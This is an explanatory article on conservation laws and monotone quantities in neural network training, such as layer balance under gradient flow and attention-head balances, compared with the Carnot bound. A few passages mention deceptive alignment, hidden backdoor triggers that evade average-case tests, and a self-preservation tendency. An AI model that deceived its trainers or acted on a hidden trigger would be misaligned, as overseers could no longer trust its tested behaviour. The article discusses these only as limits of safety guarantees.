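# Conserved and monotone quantities that constrain trained neural networks

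## What conservation and entropy laws guarantee, and what a neural network would need

Two laws of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, apply to every machine regardless of its design. The total energy of an isolated system stays constant, whatever happens inside it. Its entropy, a measure of how far the energy has spread out and so become useless for doing work, never falls. Physicists can therefore reject a proposed perpetual motion machine without knowing how it works.

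A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by fitting examples. The language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters, and their developers can read every one but still cannot deduce how a model will respond to an unfamiliar request. Some researchers therefore look for quantities that would constrain networks as energy and entropy constrain machines. Such a quantity would have to be easy to compute, and its constraint would have to hold whatever values training gives the parameters.

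### The Carnot bound

The classic guarantee of this kind concerns heat engines, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot found it in 1824. A heat engine draws heat $Q_h$ from a hot source at temperature $T_h$, turns part of it into work $W$, and dumps the remainder $Q_c$ into something cold at temperature $T_c$. After each cycle the engine is back in its starting condition, so it has stored no energy and kept no entropy. Two constraints follow:

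- Energy out equals energy in, so $W = Q_h - Q_c$.
- The hot source loses entropy $Q_h/T_h$ and the cold one gains $Q_c/T_c$. The total cannot fall, so $Q_c/T_c \ge Q_h/T_h$.

Putting the second into the first gives

$$\frac{W}{Q_h} \le 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}.$$

An engine running between a source at 600 K and a sink at 300 K (kelvin are measured from absolute zero, and 300 K is a warm day) can convert at most $1 - 300/600$, or 50%, of the heat it takes in into work. If an inventor claimed 70%, the engine would have to turn 700 of every 1,000 joules of heat into work and pass 300 to the sink. The source would lose 1000/600 = 1.67 J/K of entropy and the sink would gain only 300/300 = 1.00 J/K, so total entropy would fall by 0.67 J/K. The second law forbids this, so we can reject the claim without inspecting the engine.

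The efficiency limit that an ideal engine reaches also holds for real engines, because their defects only lower their efficiency. *Chapter 15 Thermodynamics*, from a university physics textbook, attributes the shortfall of real engines to friction and turbulence, which send extra heat to the surroundings.

Carnot's formula applies only to engines that run on a temperature difference. A fuel cell turns chemical energy into electricity without one, so the formula does not apply to it, though the second law still does. The formula also limits only efficiency, so it does not rule out other failures, such as a burst boiler.

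### Conserved quantities, monotone quantities and resource bounds

Three kinds of limit come up when people look for similar laws in neural networks:

- A *conserved quantity* is a function of a system's state that keeps its starting value as the system evolves. The chips on a poker table pass from player to player, but the total stays the same until someone buys in.
- A *monotone quantity* is a function of a system's state that can change in one direction only. The mileage on a car's odometer goes up, never down.
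- A *resource bound* is a limit on what a system can do, set by some countable resource. A car with a 50-litre tank that burns 5 litres per 100 km cannot go further than 1,000 km without refuelling.

The petrol example concerns what the car does, but the odometer and poker chip examples concern a system's history, and it takes a further step to get from history to a limit on behaviour. Energy conservation limits what an engine can do because work is a form of energy. A conserved quantity unrelated to work could be just as exact without limiting the work an engine can do. Similarly, a conserved quantity in a neural network limits the behaviour we care about only if the two are related.

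### The network and its training

Mathematically, a network is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that takes an input $x$ and computes an output using parameters $\theta$. A small one might multiply $x$ by a matrix of parameters, replace every negative result with zero, and multiply by a second matrix. Training needs a set of $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, and a penalty $\ell$ for getting an example wrong. The *loss* is the average penalty:

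$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

For a language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text, $y_i$ is the next word or word fragment, and the penalty is large when the model gave $y_i$ a low probability.

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the other way. The cleanest version is *gradient flow*, in which the parameters slide continuously downhill:

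$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

Theorists usually work with this equation, and *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) takes it as the standard model of training. No one trains a large network this way, since a computer has to move in steps and computing the gradient over all the data at each step costs too much. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) takes steps of finite size $\eta$, the learning rate, and estimates each gradient $g_t$ from a small random batch of examples:

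$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

*Adam*, a widely used optimiser, departs further. It keeps running averages of recent gradients, $m_t$, and of their squares, $v_t$, and moves each parameter by roughly $-\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Because of the division by $\sqrt{v_t}$, parameters with persistently tiny gradients take steps about as large as those with huge gradients, so the path is no longer the steepest way down. Adaptive methods like Adam consistently beat plain SGD at training large language models, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the reason among the field's open questions.

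Under gradient flow, *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a conserved quantity as a function $I$ of the parameters that satisfies $I(\theta(t)) = I(\theta(0))$ at all times and for every dataset. By the chain rule, this is equivalent to $\nabla I$ being perpendicular to the gradient of the loss on every example. Because the condition must hold for every dataset, the law is a property of the architecture and can be established without inspecting the data. Many known cases come from symmetries of the network, as in Noether's theorem in physics, though *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) finds that the link is subtler than earlier work assumed.

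### The falling loss

One monotone quantity comes for free. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 \le 0,$$

so the loss never rises, for any architecture with a differentiable loss and any dataset. This looks a good deal like a second law. Physicists have built a whole dictionary on the resemblance: in the version that Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give, the loss plays the energy, the parameters play the molecules and the random sampling in SGD plays the temperature. They also warn that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, since it depends on the data and shifts when the training protocol changes, and that SGD need not settle into any thermal equilibrium, which is why studies of entropy production in training treat it as a system out of balance.

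For safety purposes, the falling loss has two defects. The smaller one is that the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall once the steps are finite. Take a one-parameter loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$ with curvature $\lambda$. A gradient step replaces $\theta$ with $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.25$, the new value is $-1.5\,\theta$, so the step overshoots the minimum, lands higher on the other side and multiplies the loss by 2.25. The loss rises in this way whenever the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, and real training tends toward that point. Simon and colleagues describe experiments with three architectures on a standard set of small images, all using gradients from the full dataset. The steepest curvature climbed during training until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, oscillation is normal, and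 a loss that falls in the long run may rise on a given step.

The larger defect would remain even if the loss fell perfectly, because the loss is an average over the training examples and does not constrain the network's outputs on other inputs. Suppose the data consist of two points, input 0 with output 0 and input 1 with output 1. The functions $x$ and $x^2$ both fit these points with zero loss, but at input 10 they return 10 and 100. A large network has far more freedom than this, and a huge number of parameter settings reach much the same loss.

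Testing on fresh examples gives evidence about a model's average behaviour on inputs like those in the test. It gives weak evidence about rare inputs, and weaker evidence about inputs that an attacker picks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. It argues that the usual safety measures, which train and probe a model's outward behaviour, are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training and testing while pursuing some other aim. A deceptive model and a non-deceptive one could show the same loss at every step.

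### Four tests for a candidate law

What separates Carnot's bound from the falling loss comes down to four questions, and any proposed law for neural networks has to face them:

- (a) Does the law hold for training or use as people actually practise it, with finite steps, sampled data and optimisers like Adam?
- (b) Can someone compute it without understanding the network's internals?
- (c) Does it cover every network of its class, including the worst?
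- (d) Does it bound something the network does, tightly enough to exclude a harm?

Carnot's bound meets all of these criteria. It holds for engines with friction as well as ideal ones, and computing it requires only two temperatures. It also holds when an engine's designer lies about its efficiency, which is the quantity the bound limits. The decreasing loss does well on (b) and, under gradient flow, on (c). It fails (a) when training takes finite steps, and it fails (d) completely.

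Scientists are most inclined to relax test (c). Simon and colleagues say that the theory they hope for will favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Their best example is the neural scaling laws, which describe how a network's final loss on unseen data falls as a smooth power of the computation, the data and the number of parameters. These laws are among the most useful regularities in the field, but they would also fit a network with a planted hidden trigger, provided the trigger was rare enough to barely affect the average loss. Predictions about typical networks are good science but guarantee little, since the network that causes concern may not be typical.

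*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) examined published guarantees for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control, and found that they rarely state what they assume about any neural network in the system. When such a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. Many of the guarantees also don't make clear whether they rule out failure or only make it improbable.

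### Whether to expect such laws at all

Sceptics point out that, for any finite list of test inputs, a large enough architecture contains a network that gets all of them right and does something terrible on the next one. A law that covers the whole class must also hold for that network, so it can only forbid what no network in the class could do. Tests (c) and (d) are therefore in tension, because the wider the class, the less a law about it can exclude.

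*AI and World Models* (2026) argues more bluntly that trustworthy general predictions about a particular network are practically impossible, because any theory of it would depend on billions of connection weights, and that passing a test case shows only that the network passes that case. The second claim is right, but a large number of components doesn't by itself rule out prediction. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and engineers predict its pressure from three or four numbers. There is still a decent reason to think networks are harder to predict than gases. Molecules move at random and their details average out, whereas training adjusts the weights to work together, so a few of them might produce a behaviour that no average reveals.

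Complexity theory provides stronger evidence. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks with no nonlinearity, the simplest kind. When the parameters are known exactly, a computer can settle the usual verification questions about these networks efficiently. When the parameters are uncertain, even within very narrow ranges, verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers, which no known algorithm does efficiently. This is a serious obstacle to exact answers for every network, but less of an obstacle to bounds, which can be useful even when they are loose. Carnot's formula, for example, gives an upper limit on the efficiency of heat engines, not the efficiency of any particular engine.

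The strongest claim on the sceptical side is in a 2025 preprint. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* argues that a useful network must hold a great deal of information about its task, which sets a minimum complexity, and that this minimum always exceeds the maximum complexity at which a network can be safe. The minimum is plausible, but showing that it exceeds the maximum requires numbers for both in the same units, and a definition of safety that matches actual harms. The conclusion is best treated as only a claim. Although the argument is sceptical, it is itself a resource bound on what networks can do.

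Classical learning theory already offers worst-case guarantees, but Huang and Deng report that it often fails to explain how large modern networks behave in practice, which is a stronger objection than any of these arguments. Those guarantees meet test (c), but for large networks they tend to be too loose to meet test (d).

History gives some reason for hope. Steam engines preceded thermodynamics, as Simon and colleagues point out, and Kepler, Boyle and Ohm found their laws long before anyone could derive them from something deeper. Carnot is an even better example than the ones they choose, because his bound on the efficiency of heat engines still holds even though he worked within the caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a kind of fluid. Thermodynamics can also be formulated without molecules. *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics* (2025) summarises the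 axioms of the physicists Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason, which refer only to large-scale states and which of them can turn into which others without an exchange of heat. Entropy is then a quantity that records this ordering.

Neural networks are also easier to measure than steam, because researchers can record every weight and gradient and rerun the experiment. Simon and colleagues therefore see the obstacle as the networks' complexity, not a lack of access to their internals. They answer the complaint that decades of theory have produced no such laws by arguing that the systems worth explaining are recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

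Most of the historical examples are the wrong kind of law, though. Ohm's and Hooke's laws describe how materials normally behave, and a spring stretched too far stops obeying Hooke's law. Carnot's bound is different because it rules out certain outcomes. Greenspan (2025), in *Is AI Physical?*, raises the possibility that physics could supply something like its no-go theorems, proofs that a thing cannot happen, for intelligent systems. Her example is that nobody can enumerate all the ways an AI agent might interact with the world, because small initial differences grow into large ones. This limits how well we can predict the agent but doesn't constrain its behavior. She is also wary of applying physicists' methods to AI, noting that theoretical physicists over-value simplicity and that their habits may work only because existing physics supports them.

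*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) goes much further and proposes to ground safety in conserved physical quantities, whatever a system's architecture or programming. The idea is speculative. Its main result is that sustained information processing biases a system towards preserving the internal structures that make it intelligent, and this tendency to self-preservation does not guarantee safety. Physical laws do bind every computer, but a chip conserves energy whether the text it produces is harmless or a recipe for a weapon.

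As the sceptics argue, a large architecture can represent almost any function, so a law that covers the whole class will barely constrain which function a particular network computes. But a law can still limit how much a network can do. For example, a model whose parameters fill one gigabyte cannot reproduce two gigabytes of random data, however it was trained. Another option is to narrow the class, for instance by restricting the training procedure so that the worst network never arises, but then the guarantee is only as good as the evidence that developers kept to the restriction.

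## Layer balance: what symmetry conserves in idealised training

The best-known conserved quantity of gradient flow compares the sizes of neighbouring weight matrices. It first appeared around 2014 in work on linear networks, where deriving it takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the law

A two-layer linear network computes $f(x) = UV^\top x$. The matrix $V^\top$ turns an input of $m$ numbers into $r$ intermediate numbers, one for each *hidden unit*, and $U$ turns those into $n$ outputs. Column $v_k$ of $V$ holds the weights coming into hidden unit $k$, and column $u_k$ of $U$ holds the weights going out of it.

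The loss depends on the weights only through the product $P = UV^\top$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $P$. By the chain rule, gradient flow is

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = -GV, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = -G^\top U.$$

The product rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(U^\top U) = -V^\top G^\top U - U^\top G V, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(V^\top V) = -U^\top G V - V^\top G^\top U.$$

The two right-hand sides are identical, so the matrix $U^\top U - V^\top V$, called the *layer balance*, does not change. Its $k$-th diagonal entry is $\lVert u_k\rVert^2 - \lVert v_k\rVert^2$, the squared length of the weights leaving unit $k$ minus the squared length of those entering it. The entry for units $k$ and $l$ is $u_k\cdot u_l - v_k\cdot v_l$.

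The data, the targets and the choice of penalty enter the calculation only through $G$, which cancels, so the law holds for every dataset, including one chosen by an attacker, and even if the dataset changes halfway through training. Computing the balance takes two matrix multiplications and doesn't require understanding what the network does. Layer balance therefore does as well as Carnot's bound on tests (b) and (c).

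### Two starts that reach the same function

The smallest example has one weight in each layer, so that $f(x) = uvx$. Train it on a single example, input 1 with output 1, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$. Gradient flow is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1-uv)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = (1-uv)\,u,$$

and the balance is the single number $u^2 - v^2$. Any pair with $uv = 1$ fits the example perfectly, so the solutions form a curve.

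If training starts at $u = 2$, $v = 0$, the balance $u^2 - v^2$ is 4 and stays 4. At the end of training, $uv = 1$. Substituting $v = 1/u$ into $u^2 - v^2 = 4$ gives $u^4 - 4u^2 - 1 = 0$, so $u^2 = 2 + \sqrt{5}$, and the flow ends near $u = 2.06$, $v = 0.49$. A balanced start such as $u = v = 0.1$ has $u^2 - v^2 = 0$ and ends at $u = v = 1$.

Both networks compute $f(x) = x$. The balance determines which of many equivalent parameter settings training reaches, but in this example it does not affect the finished network's behaviour.

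It does affect the training. Writing $p = uv$ for the product and $c = u^2 - v^2$ for the balance, the two equations combine into one:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (1-p)\sqrt{c^2 + 4p^2}.$$

The unbalanced network starts with $p = 0$ and $c = 4$, so $p$ grows at a rate of 4. The balanced one starts with $p = 0.01$ and $c = 0$, so its $p$ grows at a rate of about 0.02, some 200 times more slowly. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) derive a similar equation for a hidden unit with several inputs. It depends on the individual weights only through their balance at the start.

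### Noether's theorem, and why it does not carry over directly

The cancellation of $G$ reflects a symmetry. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $S$, replacing $U$ with $US$ and $V$ with $V(S^{-1})^\top$ leaves $UV^\top$ unchanged, because $USS^{-1}V^\top = UV^\top$. A *parameter symmetry* is a change to the parameters that leaves the network's function, or its loss, unchanged.

In 1918, Emmy Noether published a theorem linking symmetries to conservation laws in physics. It applies to systems with a Lagrangian, a function of position and velocity that usually equals kinetic energy minus potential energy. Such a system follows a path that makes the integral of the Lagrangian over time stationary. Noether proved that every continuous change of position that leaves the Lagrangian unchanged has a corresponding conserved quantity. For example, a puck of mass $M$ on frictionless ice has the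 Lagrangian $\tfrac{1}{2}M\dot q^2$, where $q$ is its position and $\dot q$ its velocity. Shifting the puck's position doesn't change the Lagrangian, so its momentum $M\dot q$ is conserved. Similarly, rotational symmetry implies that angular momentum is conserved.

Gradient flow has no Lagrangian, as Khang Nguyen and Guido Montúfar point out in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*. A force sets an object's acceleration, but the loss gradient sets the parameters' velocity directly, so they have no inertia and no momentum to conserve. The effect of a symmetry is more drastic as a result. In a direction where the landscape is flat, the puck glides at constant speed, whereas the parameters do not move at all. If $\chi(\theta)$ is the direction in which a symmetry shifts the parameters $\theta$, then

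$$\dot\theta \cdot \chi(\theta) = 0$$

throughout training. This restricts only the velocity. To get a conservation law out of it, one has to find a function $h$ whose gradient is $\chi$, since then $dh/dt = \nabla h\cdot\dot\theta = 0$.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked this out for three symmetries that are common in modern networks:

- *Translation.* Adding the same number to a whole group of weights has no effect. This happens just before a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The sum of these weights stays constant, so they move on a flat plane.
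- *Scale.* Multiplying a group of weights by the same positive number has no effect. Batch normalisation, which divides a unit's signal by its spread over the current batch of examples, cancels any such factor. The norm of these weights (their length as a vector) stays constant, so they move on a sphere.
- *Rescale.* Multiplying one group of weights by a number and dividing another group by it has no effect. The difference between the squared norms stays constant, so the weights move on a hyperbola, as $u$ and $v$ did above.

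Rescale symmetry explains why a form of layer balance still holds in nonlinear networks. The usual nonlinearity, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling a ReLU's input therefore doubles its output, so halving the outgoing weights restores the original function.

Kunin and colleagues' general theorem covers only symmetries that meet an additional condition, so it does not cover every conservation law. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example $f(x) = w_1 e^{2w_2}x$, for which gradient flow conserves $w_2 - w_1^2$ although the underlying symmetry fails that condition.

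### More symmetries than laws

The analogy with physics fails altogether for rotations. Applying the same rotation to $U$ and $V$ in a linear network rotates the hidden units but leaves the function unchanged, so a physicist would expect a conserved angular momentum.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, show why rotations give no conserved quantity. They consider symmetries that shift $\theta$ in the direction $M\theta$ for some matrix $M$, which make $\dot\theta^\top M\theta$ zero under gradient flow. When $M$ is symmetric, $\dot\theta^\top M\theta$ is half the rate of change of $\theta^\top M\theta$, so $\theta^\top M\theta$ stays constant. For rotations, $M$ is antisymmetric and $\theta^\top M\theta$ is zero for every $\theta$, which places no constraint on training. The symmetry gives only a relation between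 velocities, by which the angular momenta of the two layers cancel at every moment.

A restriction on velocity can hold at every instant and still leave every position reachable. A car is under a similar restriction because its wheels prevent it from moving sideways, but a driver can still get it into a parking space by going forward and back while turning the steering wheel.

Nguyen and Montúfar give the general criterion. A symmetry gives a conservation law, at least locally, exactly when its direction field $\chi$ is *closed*, which means that $\partial\chi_i/\partial\theta_j = \partial\chi_j/\partial\theta_i$ for every pair of parameters. The rescale field $(u, -v)$ is closed, since both cross derivatives are zero. The rotation field $(-v, u)$ has cross derivatives of $-1$ and $+1$, so it is not closed. It cannot be the gradient of any function, because that function would increase all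 the way around a circle and still have to return to its starting value.

Conversely, every conservation law gives a symmetry. If $h$ is a conservation law, its gradient is perpendicular to every loss gradient, so moving the parameters along $\nabla h$ leaves the loss unchanged on every dataset. Following $\nabla h$ may carry the parameters to infinity in a finite time, in which case the symmetry is only local.

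Nguyen and Montúfar illustrate the mismatch with a linear network that has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and so eight weights. It has four independent symmetries:

- stretching the outgoing weights of the first hidden unit while shrinking its incoming weights by the same factor;
- doing the same to the second hidden unit;
- mixing the two units by a symmetric matrix in $U$ and its inverse in $V$;
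- rotating the two units.

The layer balance is a symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix, so it has three independent entries. The first three symmetries account for these, and the rotation adds no further conserved quantity. The gap between the number of symmetries and the number of conservation laws grows with more hidden units. According to Zhao and colleagues, a linear network with $r$ hidden units typically has $r^2$ independent directions that leave its function unchanged (as long as $r$ does not exceed the larger of the input and output sizes) but only $r(r+1)/2$ conservation laws. At $r = 100$, there are 10,000 directions and 5,050 laws.

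The conservation laws do not always determine a unique endpoint of training. Rotating the hidden units of a balanced linear network, one with $U^\top U = V^\top V$, changes neither its function nor its balance, so the balance condition does not fix which of these rotated copies training reaches.

### Testing for a law and counting them all

We can often show that a conserved quantity's gradient is perpendicular to every loss gradient without checking examples one at a time. For $f(x) = uvx$, the loss gradient on any example is a multiple of $(v, u)$. The gradient of $u^2 - v^2$ is $(2u, -2v)$, and its dot product with $(v, u)$ is $2uv - 2uv = 0$, so it is perpendicular to the loss gradient for every dataset.

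Marcotte and colleagues proved that a similar shortcut works for linear networks of any depth and for two-layer ReLU networks, with the usual losses. A candidate conserved quantity only needs to be checked against the gradients of a finite list of products. These are the entries of $UV^\top$ for the two-layer linear network, and the entries of $u_kv_k^\top$ for each hidden unit of the ReLU network. Since the products are polynomials in the weights, polynomial laws can be found with ordinary algebra, and they wrote a program to do this.

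Finding some conservation laws does not show that there are no others. Counting them requires excluding redundant ones, since the square of a conserved quantity is also conserved but adds no constraint. Marcotte and colleagues therefore call laws independent when their gradients are linearly independent. A network with $D$ parameters can have at most $D - w$ independent laws, where $w$ is the number of linearly independent directions that loss gradients can take.

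The true number of laws can be smaller. Suppose training follows one dataset briefly, then a second, then reverses the first motion and then the second. The parameters may end up displaced in a direction that neither dataset provides alone. Mathematicians call this displacement the *Lie bracket* of the two motions. A law must also hold under these displacements, so each new independent direction removes one possible law. The number of independent laws is exactly $D$ minus the number of independent directions, including those from brackets. In the eight-weight network above, loss gradients span four directions and brackets add a fifth, which leaves three laws.

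With this method, Marcotte and colleagues showed that the known laws for two-layer networks are *complete*, meaning that no other independent law exists:

- For a linear network, all laws are functions of the entries of $U^\top U - V^\top V$.
- For a ReLU network, there is exactly one law for each hidden unit, $\lVert u_k\rVert^2 - \lVert v_k\rVert^2$, provided that no two units switch on and off along the same boundary.

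The ReLU network has far fewer conserved quantities because mixing two hidden units before a ReLU changes the result, so the only remaining symmetry is the separate rescaling of each unit.

Ignoring biases, a ReLU network with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 hidden units and 1,024 outputs has $(1{,}024 + 1{,}024)\times 4{,}096 = 8{,}388{,}608$ weights and 4,096 conservation laws. Fixing the values of all the conserved quantities removes about 0.05% of the directions in which the parameters could move.

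In 2023 it was still an open problem whether deeper networks of the same kinds have further conservation laws, although the program found none in the examples the researchers tried.

### Convolutions, skip connections and attention

*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extended the count of conservation laws to several other kinds of layer used in modern networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each hidden channel collects the results from its own filters. With ReLUs, such a layer has exactly one conserved quantity per hidden channel, the total squared size of the channel's outgoing filters minus that of its incoming ones.

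A residual block adds its input back to its output, so that $x$ becomes $x + g(\theta, x)$. This *skip connection* does not change the block's conservation laws, because the added $x$ has zero derivative with respect to $\theta$. But skip connections do break the chain of balances between successive layers of a plain deep network. For convolutional networks built of residual blocks, the 2025 paper proves that no law relates only the outgoing weights of one block to the incoming weights of the next, at least when the filters are as wide as the image. Laws involving larger groups of weights are harder to rule out. Numerical checks on networks with two residual blocks found none, except in networks with a single input. For example, a toy single-input network with four weights has three laws instead of the expected two.

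Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. For each word fragment, or token, it computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* using the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value to bring in, and an output matrix $W_O$ is then applied to the result. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the computation only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_VW_O^\top$. Each product has the same form as the two-layer linear network, so each has its own balance. The 2025 paper shows that a single attention head has no other conservation laws.

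Language models run many attention heads in parallel. Marcotte and colleagues showed in 2025 that each head conserves its own pair of balances, but they could not establish whether the heads together obey any further conservation laws. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* later offered a proof that they do not, but Nguyen and Montúfar found that it is missing a step. The proof reduces the problem to a system of differential equations, but does not justify its claim that every solution, near ordinary points, is a function of the known laws. That claim is what it means for the known laws to be complete, so the proof as written does not establish completeness.

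They supplied a different proof, and for a more general case. In *grouped-query attention*, which many recent models use because it makes generating text faster, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The conserved quantities for each group are

$$\sum_i W_{Q,i}^\top W_{Q,i} - W_K^\top W_K \quad\text{and}\quad W_V^\top W_V - \sum_i W_{O,i}^\top W_{O,i},$$

where $i$ runs over the heads in the group. Ordinary multi-head attention is the case with one head per group. The proof needs every matrix to have full rank and no two heads to use the same $W_QW_K^\top$, conditions that hold for almost all parameter values.

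Nguyen and Montúfar found another gap in the 2025 paper by Marcotte and colleagues, in the argument that any further conservation law is locally a function of those in a complete set. They closed it with a separate argument. In both cases the earlier conclusion stands with a different justification.

| Layer | Constant under gradient flow | Number of laws | Proof that there are no others |
|---|---|---|---|
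| Two-layer linear, $r$ hidden units | Entries of $U^\top U - V^\top V$ | Up to $r(r+1)/2$ | Marcotte and colleagues, 2023 |
| Two-layer ReLU, $r$ hidden units | $\lVert u_k\rVert^2 - \lVert v_k\rVert^2$ for each unit | $r$ | Marcotte and colleagues, 2023 |
| Convolutional ReLU | Squared size of outgoing minus incoming filters, for each hidden channel | One per hidden channel | Marcotte and colleagues, 2025 |
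| Final softmax classifier | Sum of the weights from each input to all classes | One per input | Marcotte and colleagues, 2025 |
| Single attention head of width $d$ | Query–key balance and value–output balance | Up to $d(d+1)$ | Marcotte and colleagues, 2025 |
| Multi-head or grouped-query attention | The same two balances for each group | $d(d+1)$ per group | Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026 |

An attention layer with 12 heads, each 64 wide, on tokens of 768 numbers has about 2.36 million weights. Each head has $64 \times 65 = 4{,}160$ conservation laws, so the layer has 49,920, about 2% of the number of weights.

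### What the laws leave free

The share of parameters that the laws constrain is a poor guide to how much they restrict the network's function. By the formula of Marcotte and colleagues, a linear network with the dimensions of the ReLU example, 1,024 inputs and outputs and 4,096 hidden units, has 6,292,480 independent laws among its 8,388,608 weights, which rule out three quarters of the directions the weights could move in. But from almost any start, gradient flow can train the network to match any $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ target matrix exactly. The laws keep the weights bounded, and when the weights have full rank, the flow can stop only at a perfect fit.

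The ReLU network's laws do not exclude any function from its repertoire either. What hidden unit $k$ contributes to the output depends on the directions of $u_k$ and $v_k$ and on the product of their lengths, $p = \lVert u_k\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert$. The law fixes $c = \lVert u_k\rVert^2 - \lVert v_k\rVert^2$. For any values of $p$ and $c$, the choice

$$\lVert u_k\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c + \sqrt{c^2 + 4p^2}\right)$$

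satisfies both. Every function that the architecture can compute is therefore available at every value of the balance.

The starting balance can still influence which function training settles on, when the data leave a choice. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit, $f(x) = u(v_1x_1 + v_2x_2)$, and train it only on the input $(1, 0)$ with target 1. Since $x_2$ is zero in the training data, $v_2$ never changes. Now compare two starts:

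| Start | Function at the start | Final $u$ | Function after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 2$, $v_1 = 0$, $v_2 = 0.1$ | $0.2\,x_2$ | 2.06 | $x_1 + 0.21\,x_2$ |
| $u = 0.2$, $v_1 = 0$, $v_2 = 1$ | $0.2\,x_2$ | 1.01 | $x_1 + 1.01\,x_2$ |

Both networks start as the same function and fit the same example perfectly, but after training they give 0.21 and 1.01 on the input $(0, 1)$. They differ only because the weight was divided differently between the layers at the start. In practice that division varies little. Zhao and colleagues found that common initialisation methods confine the conserved quantities to a narrow range, so gradient flow explores only a small part of the available solutions. This helps predict training, but it doesn't limit behaviour, because different initial weights can give a different result.

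In one special case the law does bound an output. Suppose a ReLU network without offsets has a single output, so that each $u_k$ is a number, and every $u_k$ starts positive and larger than the length of its unit's incoming weights. Then $u_k^2 - \lVert v_k\rVert^2$ is positive and stays positive, so $u_k$ can never reach zero or become negative. Because a ReLU's output is never negative, the network's output cannot fall below zero on any input, whatever data it trains on.

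This is the kind of worst-case guarantee about behaviour that test (d) requires, though squaring the outputs would be a better way to make them non-negative. The guarantee fails for networks with two or more outputs, because $u_k$ is then a vector and can reverse direction without shrinking to zero. Even with one output, it depends on exact gradient flow, since a finite step can carry $u_k$ across zero and Adam does not preserve the balance.

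## Layer balance under real optimisers, and its trace in the trained network

Gradient flow conserves layer balance exactly, but developers train with finite steps, usually add a penalty on large weights, and often use Adam. Each of these changes the balance differently. The two-weight network from the previous section is small enough that we can follow each change. We train it on the same example, starting at $u = 2$, $v = 0$, where the balance is 4.

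### Finite steps and sampled data

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ replaces $U$ with $U - \eta GV$ and $V$ with $V - \eta G^\top U$. Multiplying out the new balance gives

$$U^\top U - V^\top V + \eta^2\left(V^\top G^\top G V - U^\top G G^\top U\right).$$

The terms in $\eta$ cancel as they do in gradient flow. For one hidden unit, this leaves an error of $\eta^2$ times the difference between the squared gradient norms on its outgoing and incoming weights.

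In the two-weight network, each step multiplies the balance $c$ by $1 - \eta^2(uv-1)^2$. Over training, the balance falls from 4 to 3.94 with $\eta = 0.1$, but to 0.115 with $\eta = 0.6$. The larger drop is due to the curvature of the loss, which at a solution is $u^2 + v^2 = \sqrt{c^2+4}$. For $c = 4$ the curvature is 4.47, but a step size of 0.6 is stable only where the curvature is below $2/0.6 = 3.33$. Gradient descent therefore overshoots, oscillates, and settles at a flatter point on the curve $uv = 1$, where the two weights are nearly equal.

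Sampling the data does not break the law by itself, because the gradient of the balance is perpendicular to the loss gradient on every batch. Marcotte and colleagues used this in 2025 to bound the drift under SGD. If $h$ is the conserved quantity and $\eta_i$ the size of step $i$, then after $k$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert h(\theta_k) - h(\theta_0)\rvert \;\le\; \frac{C_h C_L}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\eta_i^2.$$

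Here $C_h$ limits the curvature of $h$, which is 2 for the balance of a single unit, and $C_L$ limits the average squared length of the gradients. With a constant step size the bound grows as $\eta^2 k$, because each step can add an error of order $\eta^2$. If the steps shrink as $\eta_0/(k+1)$, the sum of their squares never exceeds $1.65\,\eta_0^2$, so the drift stays bounded. Marcotte and colleagues note that deep networks do not in general have a finite $C_L$, so they measured the constants in their experiments and found them fairly small.

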